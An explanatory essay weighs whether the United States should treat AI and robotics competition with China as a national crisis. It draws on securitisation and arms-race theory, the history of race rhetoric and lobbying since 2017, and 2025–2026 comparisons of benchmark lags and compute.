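# Should the United States treat AI and robotics competition with China as a national crisis?

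## What it means to treat a technology contest as a national crisis

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both are putting it into robots. Many American officials, companies and commissions believe the United States must stay ahead of China, and some want the government to act as it would in a national emergency. Critics reply that the two countries are not really in a race, or that an emergency response would lead to haste and weaker safeguards without making anyone safer. Judging between these views requires some vocabulary from computing and some theory from international security.

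### The contest and its terms

Private companies do most of the competing. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. An AI model is a program that learns its abilities from large quantities of data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running these models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. American firms design the best of these chips, and the US government uses export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) to keep many of them from Chinese buyers.

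Physical AI, also called embodied AI, senses and acts in the physical world through machines such as factory robots, drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape so that they can work in places built for people. Success in physical AI depends on motors, batteries, sensors and factories as well as software, so a country can lead in AI models and still trail in this field.

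Many developers think AI is heading toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Some people expect superintelligence to follow quickly from AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The first country to get there might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who found that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him once he had learned the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wang doubts that such an advantage is achievable,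 because he expects Chinese developers to follow closely behind any American breakthrough.

### Three positions that often get confused

Under *ordinary competitiveness policy*, a government helps an industry with the same tools and procedures it would use for any promising sector. For example, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, recommends that the Treasury issue guidance confirming that many AI training courses may qualify as educational assistance. Employers could then reimburse their workers for these courses tax-free, which people could favour without fearing China.

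A government that makes AI a *high priority* gives it money and senior officials' attention ahead of other aims, but still follows normal law, budgets and review. The Action Plan mostly fits this description. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 federal policy goals in the plan. Most of them are jobs for existing agencies. For example, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would regularly compare AI adoption by American and rival security services, and adapt their own programmes accordingly.

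*Crisis footing* means treating a problem as so serious and urgent that it justifies exceptional spending, powers or exemptions from normal rules. The Action Plan also does this to a small degree. The section on robotics and other advanced manufacturing in AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists Title III of the Defense Production Act among the powers that agencies should use. The act dates from the Korean War, and Title III allows the president to use loans, grants and promised purchases to get companies to build capacity that national defence needs and the market has not supplied. This is a mild example, since presidents have also used Title III when there was no crisis. Title I would be a clearer one. It allows the government to make firms fill its orders before everyone else's, and a president who used it to send chips to one favoured AI developer would clearly be on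 a crisis footing.

The confusion matters because people often use evidence for one position to support another. For example, someone might show that Chinese models are improving fast and conclude that data centres should skip environmental review. The improvement is a fair reason to give AI more attention, but skipping review needs much more justification.

### The five premises of the crisis claim

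What more it needs can be set out as five premises.

1. **The American lead is at risk.** This is partly a question of measurement. Analysts often express the gap as a time lag: how many months the follower takes to match what the leader could already do. The answer may differ between frontier models, chips and robots.
2. **Losing the lead would do lasting harm.** Second place is sometimes merely annoying. The premise requires damage that the United States could not repair by catching up later.
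3. **China seeks the same prize.** If Chinese leaders care more about diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy, than about reaching superintelligence first, then the two countries are at least partly running in different directions.
4. **Time is short.** Exceptional measures make sense when waiting for the normal process would close off the chance to act. A contest that lasts thirty years leaves room for legislation.
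5. **Exceptional measures would help more than they cost.** A danger can be real and urgent while the proposed remedy does nothing about it, or makes it worse.

The following sections examine these five premises in turn. The argument depends on all of them being true. A reader who gave each one an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). But the premises are not independent. If superintelligence is close and the first country to build it could dominate the rest, the second and fourth premises both become much more likely. The third is also less essential than the others, because China could overtake the United States and harm it without ever having aimed at the same goal. Still, a strong case for one premise does little to establish the whole argument.

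Most of the disagreement about what sort of contest this is concerns the second premise. Roggeveen objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line, a winner and a loser. He thinks the word fits only on the assumptions that AI will be a more important weapon than the atomic bomb, and that the United States and China are in a struggle for existence like the Second World War rather than a long contest for advantage like the Cold War. Being first with the bomb mattered enormously in 1945, but it is less clear how much coming second, third or fourth mattered afterwards.

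### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Political scientists call the step from "important" to "emergency" securitisation. In this political process, someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The idea took shape in the 1990s. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), treated the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. An official who applies the word to a development claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver recognised that people in power may be tempted to use the word to take control of an issue.

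*Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, sets out the fuller theory, which has four parts. A *securitising actor*, usually someone with authority, declares that a threat exists. The *referent object* is whatever the actor says must survive, most often the state, though it can be an economy, a culture or an ecosystem. An *audience* has to accept the claim. The *emergency measure* is the step outside normal rules that acceptance makes possible. Until the audience accepts the claim, the declaration is only a "securitising move", which may fail. The theory focuses on how a threat is declared and accepted because the size of a danger does not explain the response to it very well. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) notes that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights and go to war.

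The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the later research, criticizes the 1998 book for leaving acceptance so vague that scholars struggle to tell when it has happened. There may also be several audiences that disagree. Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but he won a vote in Parliament, and that formal support was enough to go to war.

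Donald Trump's statement at the front of the Action Plan illustrates the scheme. It describes global competitors racing to exploit AI and similar technologies, and calls it a "national security imperative" that the United States "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The securitising actor is Trump, speaking as president. The referent object is dominance, which fits the 1998 definition poorly. That definition requires something whose survival is in question, and a country can lose first place in a technology and survive. In his next sentence, about securing the country's future, Trump hints at a larger danger but does not describe it.

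Trump's sentence has no stated audience. A day after the plan came out, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that the technology industry had hailed it, and gave most prominence to a compliment from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. This is acceptance of a sort, but it comes from people whose companies stand to gain, and it is little evidence of what Congress or the public thought. The plan hardly needed a vote, since the administration meant to carry out the recommendations itself. Trump's sentence contains no emergency measure, and the body of the plan is mostly deregulation, faster permits and ordinary agency work. Altogether, this looks like an incomplete securitising move. It uses the language of national security, but the threat it describes is to rank more than to survival, and few of the measures break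 normal rules.

### A threat can be securitised and still be real

Securitisation theory does not require threats to be inflated, though many scholars of securitisation write as if the ones they study were. In *Symposium introduction*, a summary of her book on when securitisation is morally permissible, Floyd points out that studying how people construct threats is compatible with some threats being real. A government facing a highly lethal epidemic may be right to do things that would be unacceptable in a normal year.

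Floyd sets strict conditions for starting exceptional measures. There must be an objective threat to the survival or essential character of something, and that thing must deserve defending, which for a political order means meeting basic human needs and respecting those of outsiders. The actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. This last condition is stricter than the fifth premise above. A crisis programme might well work better than doing nothing and still fail it, because a well-funded ordinary programme would have done as well. Floyd allows that no real case may have met all her conditions.

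The argument over AI follows the same lines. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications and major policy documents. It found a serious case for treating AI as a security matter, because most AI has both civilian and military uses, it is harder to confine to one territory than missiles are, and armed forces are investing heavily in it. It also found critics who think that talk of a cold war exaggerates Chinese capabilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors escape regulation. The claim of exaggeration needs checking against newer measurements, because it rests on comparisons made up to 2024 and AI changes quickly. The claim about motives is stronger, but it proves less than critics sometimes suppose, because a company can profit from a true warning.

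### The security dilemma and two readings of arms races

Even a sincere response to a real threat can backfire. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. The dilemma arises because neither government can be sure whether the other is preparing to defend itself or to attack. John Herz gave the classic statement of this problem in 1950.

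Chip controls are an example. According to He and Heeks, Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to counter what it sees as threats from Chinese cyber operations and military power. Beijing has responded by denouncing a "cold war mentality" and promising to resist containment. Because hospitals and weapons laboratories use the same chips, an American official can sincerely see the controls as defensive while a Chinese official sees them as an attempt to hold back the whole economy. Trump's stated goal of unchallenged dominance makes the problem worse, because only one country can achieve it, whereas both could have adequate defences.

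In 1976, the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two long-standing explanations of arms races. They call for opposite remedies, and applying the wrong one is a serious mistake. In the *spiral model*, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and builds more weapons in reply, which increases the fear on both sides. The usual example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, and the usual remedy is mutual restraint that each side can verify. In the *deterrence model*, at least one state wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it, and war comes when the defender seems unwilling to fight. The usual example is Hitler's Germany in the 1930s, and the remedy is to build up arms and stand firm.

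Charles Glaser, another political scientist, takes a position between them. He argues that many arms races have wasted money, worsened relations and made war more likely. But he thinks even a state that wants only security can sensibly build up its arms when attack is easier than defence, when it is declining and faces a rising power, or when new technology makes obsolete the weapons that gave it an advantage. Advocates of a crisis response could claim that at least the last two conditions describe the United States today.

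Which model applies depends on what Chinese leaders want and how they would interpret an American emergency programme. An American president cannot judge this from how much China is building, because a frightened state and an ambitious one might order the same chips and drones. If Chinese leaders are mainly afraid, an emergency programme could speed up the effort it was meant to outpace.

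## Who has called for a crisis response since 2017, and what they asked for

American officials and executives have warned since 2017 that China could overtake the United States in AI. They have greatly changed what they ask for while repeating much the same warning, which some of them have used to defend opposite policies. Only a few have asked for a crisis footing in the strict sense.

### A Chinese plan and an American commission, 2017–2021

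In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The podcast Computer Says Maybe traces the whole American idea of an AI race to that document. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 history of that idea, describes some of the first reactions. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest as equal to the space race or above it. Also in 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

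Others cited Chinese competition for different purposes. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate in 2018 after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A year later the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. The only target date under discussion was 2030, which China had set.

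The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, made the first full official statement of the claim. Its 15 members were technologists, executives, academics and security officials. In the letter that opens NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021), the chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the vice chair, former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to lead the field within a decade. They also worried about the supply of chips, because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced ones.

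The commissioners set a 2025 deadline for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to become "AI-ready". They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions in the following years. They wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, an academy to train digital staff for the government, and a reserve corps of civilian technologists. According to Transformer, they also recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

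The commissioners' tone was alarmed, but they mostly proposed a high-priority programme. They wanted Congress to provide money and create institutions, and they cited as a precedent Eisenhower's interstate highways, which a Republican president and a Democratic Congress paid for in the normal way. The reasoning in the letter goes further than the requests. Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and added that America's freedom to act was shrinking. The worry is reasonable, but it would support early action against almost any uncertain threat, so it cannot show that competition with China deserves exceptional treatment.

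The report had considerable political influence. In 2022 Congress provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, slightly more than the commission had asked for. Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project as a private successor to the commission. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, believes that by then the idea of a race had grown from an occasional talking point into an institutional position shared by government, military and industry bodies.

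### AGI becomes the finish line, 2022–2024

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in the year or so before, officials went from worrying about anyone misusing advanced AI to worrying about China in particular, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls. According to Transformer, it then became popular in Washington to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good.

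Some people also cited China when arguing against regulation at home. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes testimony from *Oversight of AI*, a series of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024. It identifies "AI nationalism" as one theme of the testimony, meaning the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, agreed that something needed to be done but cautioned against "the Chinese model approach", by which he meant rules driven by the state. He thought regulation would make America more like China, whereas Zuckerberg thought it would let China win.

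Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first prominent call for a real crisis response in June 2024. In his essay "Situational Awareness", he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize its importance, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply. He also expected the government to start its own AGI project by about 2028, because he did not trust a start-up to handle the technology or protect it from spies.

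Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for something similar. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under Title I of the Defense Production Act. That makes the proposal a call for a crisis response in a way that the 2021 report is not. The commissioners set no deadline for reaching AGI, although a race to be first implies some urgency.

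The 2021 commission wanted AI throughout the armed forces and the economy, while the 2024 commission wanted the United States to have one particular capability before China did. That goal only makes sense if being first matters a great deal. Congress has not adopted the 2024 plan as written, but the comparison to the Manhattan Project caught on. In November 2025 President Trump likened his Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

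The Biden administration held much the same view at the end of its term. In January 2025, Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Biden himself was more measured in his farewell address, saying that America and not China must lead the development of AI, and also that AI could create new threats without safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the address in a critique of deregulation justified by the AI race.

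### DeepSeek and the Trump administration, 2025–2026

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. The next day Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and the Pentagon, took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". In a linked letter, he warned that the country risked falling behind and offered a five-point plan. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors thought that efficient models might need fewer chips.

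Politicians drew different lessons from DeepSeek's R1. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and urged more bipartisan work on AI. The House's select committee on China focused on chips. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia designed to fall within the export limits. The committee accused Nvidia of "skirting" the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. David Sacks, then the White House adviser in charge of AI policy, thought R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies.

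Liu and Widder compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. They see a loop in which export controls lead to a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory does well with it, and American officials treat that success as a reason for more controls. Chinese state media took the same success as proof that controls do not work. Liu and Widder conclude that commentators do more than describe the race. This goes too far if it means that nothing could settle the matter, since how many restricted chips reached DeepSeek is a factual question. But they are right that R1 changed few people's minds about policy.

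Members of both parties now describe AI as a contest with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who testified at the hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also quotes a House Republican who said at another hearing that the country was in an arms race.

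The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its cover reads "Winning the Race", and its first line places the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports that Trump told the launch event America had started the race and was going to win it. The plan sets no date for victory. It calls for deregulation, faster permits, federal efforts to discourage state AI laws, and faster AI purchasing by agencies, especially the Defense Department. At an AI conference under way in Shanghai at the time, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

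In 2026 talk of a race with China continued while the two governments moved towards talks on AI. That spring Senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives attacked him for it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Within days the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and people in Washington again asked who was winning. The Senate was then preparing measures for the annual defence bill to enforce the chip controls and crack down on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. By November, when Trump and Xi Jinping were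 about to meet in Shenzhen, the two governments had a dialogue on AI, which the White House preferred to call "superintelligence".

None of this shows whether the public agrees that there is an emergency. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites several 2026 polls to show that AI is unpopular in America. Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, Gallup found that 71% opposed having a data centre built in their area, and about three quarters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm. Because the questions were about AI in general, the polls are weak evidence of how people view competition between the two countries. Someone might oppose a data centre next door and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. The polls do suggest that an emergency programme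 with weaker safeguards would struggle to win public support.

### The robotics industry's appeal

In March 2025, the robot makers' trade group, the Association for Advancing Automation, brought companies including Tesla and Boston Dynamics to Congress to ask for a national robotics strategy. They wanted a federal office for robotics, tax incentives, and money for training and research. They pointed out that China already had a national plan, and argued that a country that lost the robotics race would also lose the AI race.

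This was a request for familiar industrial policy, most of which needs no emergency to justify it. The government went further in September 2025, when the Commerce Department began to investigate whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. It used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to impose tariffs without a vote in Congress if the department finds a threat.

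### The same appeal for opposite policies

Biden's and Trump's officials both said that the United States had to beat China, but their policies on chips were nearly opposite. Biden's officials tried to keep the best chips out of China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that near the end of his term they were also considering caps on how much computing power particular countries could buy. They finished with a rule that, according to The Wire China, limited access to American technology for countries around the world.

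The Trump administration loosened the controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration annoyed national security experts by resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China around the time it published a plan called "Winning the Race". It then proposed taking 15% of the revenue from such sales, and later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions.

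The Biden and Trump administrations had different ideas of what winning means. Many of Biden's advisers thought it meant reaching AGI first, so slowing China down made sense to them. Several of Trump's do not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which includes chips, cloud services and models. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) makes a related case for winning "the race for global adoption" on price and quantity as well as performance. Nvidia agreed with Sacks, called export controls "misguided", and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

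Anthropic takes the other side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then liberalise and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes him as saying of the chip sales, "It is mortgaging our future as a country". Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, explained the company's reasoning in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that hardware will be America's advantage for the next several years, and that American chips should not power Chinese data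 centres, whether they are trying to reach the frontier or competing for customers. David Feith of the Hudson Institute also expects compute to decide the contest.

Most of this disagreement stems from different views on how soon AGI will arrive and whether Chinese firms would learn to replace American chips anyway. Calling the competition a "race" doesn't settle either question, so when someone says a measure is necessary to win, it helps to know what they think would be won.

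*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also concludes from the chip sales that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. That seems right, at least for a race to superintelligence. A government that believed the country's survival depended on getting there first would be unlikely to sell its rival the main input for a share of the revenue. Sacks could reply that selling chips is how America wins. But then the danger he describes is a loss of market share, which is a much weaker justification for emergency powers.

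### Who gains from the claim

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the most direct study of the companies that promote the race. It traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, sets out much of the evidence, which comes from the public record: advertisements, industry white papers, testimony to Congress and companies' comments to the government, set beside contracts, donations and the careers of officials. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already considered whether the race narrative alone might encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

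AI companies, investors and a group funded by Meta have cited competition with China when arguing for or against AI policies. When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, including in every proposal, even one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, used the same argument against a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz also launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority.

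The article also reports that the data firm Palantir and Scale AI both told officials that the military had to move faster against China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Several of Trump's AI officials came from firms with a stake in AI policy. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale. According to the AI Now Institute, the industry first used the argument about China to avoid regulation and later also used it to seek subsidies, investment and export controls.

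This is convincing evidence that companies use the race to ask for things they would want anyway, but weaker evidence that the argument works. The article collects cases in which companies mentioned China, but does not count how often they lobbied without mentioning it or how often they failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how people used them. Palantir might have won its contracts on the quality of its software. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America and a critic of the race story, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but hers is only one informed opinion.

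Shakeel Hashim, one of the study's four authors, edits Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and that the foundation also funds the journalism centre where the article's author works. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, two research institutes that appear to have helped shape Biden's chip policy. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. It is hard to guess which way these ties would bias the study, which criticises companies for promoting both chip controls and deregulation. Rejecting the race story is also compatible with wanting the United States to keep its lead. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Hashim wrote that Washington should keep trying to slow Chinese AI development through chip controls and action against distillation, with an agreement between the two countries as the ultimate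 goal.

### What a speaker's interest proves

A company's stake in a claim is a reason to trust the claim less, but it does not make the claim false. It can also be hard to tell whether someone raises an alarm because they profit from it or invests because they believe it. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Critics see him as profiting from the alarm he raised, but someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would probably make the same investments.

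A company's self-interest may well explain which policy it prefers. Nvidia sells chips and wanted to sell them to China. Anthropic buys chips, and export controls hold back its Chinese rivals. But both companies say that America must win, so the self-interest of one can't explain why they agree on that.

Some advocates also argue against their own commercial interest, at least in part. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, said at an Axios event that her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled", though she also argued for exporting the rest of the American stack. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That lends his argument some credibility, though less than it would if Anthropic did not also compete with Chinese developers. Schumer and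 Cantwell had no chips or models to sell, and they are unlikely to have been repeating the administration's position, since they belong to the other party.

Checking the claims of people with a stake in the outcome is more useful than guessing their motives. The best example is Altman's 2017 claim that China had a secret project. He wanted billions of dollars, but that didn't prove the claim true or false. The reason to doubt it is that an official who had heard it came to think it was only a pitch.

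## Measuring the American lead in AI

At the end of 2026, the best American models are roughly half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones on the most common measure, and American companies have many times more computing power than Chinese companies. China generates far more electricity than the United States, and its models are very popular with people who download models and run them themselves. The first premise of the crisis claim is that the American lead is at risk. Whether that is true depends on which of these facts matter most and how reliable the numbers are.

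### Benchmark scores and the time lag

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. China's lag can be measured as the number of months between an American model reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. By mid-November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places.

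The length of the lag depends heavily on which American model starts the clock. Epoch gave these scores to five models from 2025:

| Model | Developer | Release in 2025 | Score | Margin of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April | 144.9 | 142.5–147.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba | 25 July | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
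| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

OpenAI released o4-mini and o3 on the same day. Alibaba matched o4-mini in just over three months, but DeepSeek had still not matched o3 after seven and a half. The two OpenAI models' scores differ by less than two points, which is within the uncertainty of either score. OpenAI had also announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, and counting from the announcement would put DeepSeek more than 11 months behind.

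Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, gives a different impression. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford expresses this as a gap of about 2.7%, but the percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Arena's points work like chess ratings. A model that leads by *D* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of comparisons, so with a 39-point lead, people should prefer the American model's answer only about 56% of the time. The gap may be this small because many everyday questions are easy for both models, in which case Arena would be a poor measure of how they compare on hard research or programming.

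### Why estimates of the lag range from months to years

The American lead in AI is hard to measure partly because outsiders can only test the models they have access to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners and withheld it from the public. An analyst who includes withheld models will find a longer American lead than one who compares public releases. Chinese developers may be holding back better models too, and outsiders can't easily tell which country is holding back more.

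The measured lead also depends on the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch's overall index in September, came first in mathematics but not in software engineering. A Chinese model could likewise be level with American models in one field and a year behind in another.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and soon let people download it. K3 ranked highly on public leaderboards, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) cited it among the models that put China "at the frontier of the global model race". But Heffernan describes a joint American and British assessment that found K3 well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Both judgements can be right, since a model can please most users and still be much worse at hacking. The joint assessment is more relevant to an official worried about cyberattacks.

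Critics accused Moonshot of training K3 partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand, and of distilling American models. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If they are true, K3's scores reflect what a Chinese company can do with American chips and models, and are much weaker evidence of what it could do without them.

Some of the longest estimates describe a lead the United States could have under different conditions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the country could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed loopholes in the chip controls and stopped distillation. It puts the present lead at "at least several months". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has calculated that America's advantage in compute would produce a 13-month lead without distillation. It estimates the actual lead at 6.5 months.

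Short estimates of the American lead can also come from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run the model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many well-known Chinese models are open-weight, but the gap between open-weight and closed models doesn't measure how far China is behind the United States.

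Even an accurate score is an imperfect guide to how useful a model is. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A Chinese model that matched their scores might be better or worse at such work. For easier jobs a few points may make no difference, and a buyer might reasonably choose the cheaper model. According to DIGITIMES's account of Stanford's 2026 index, Chinese developers tend to reach usable performance at lower computing cost.

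### Compute

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is the number of simple calculations it can do per second divided by the number an H100 can do. Counting chips without converting them is very misleading. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China has enough compute for frontier AI because it makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that this category includes the chips in cars and washing machines, which are useless for training frontier models.

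In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) report that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and projects 141,000 for early 2028.

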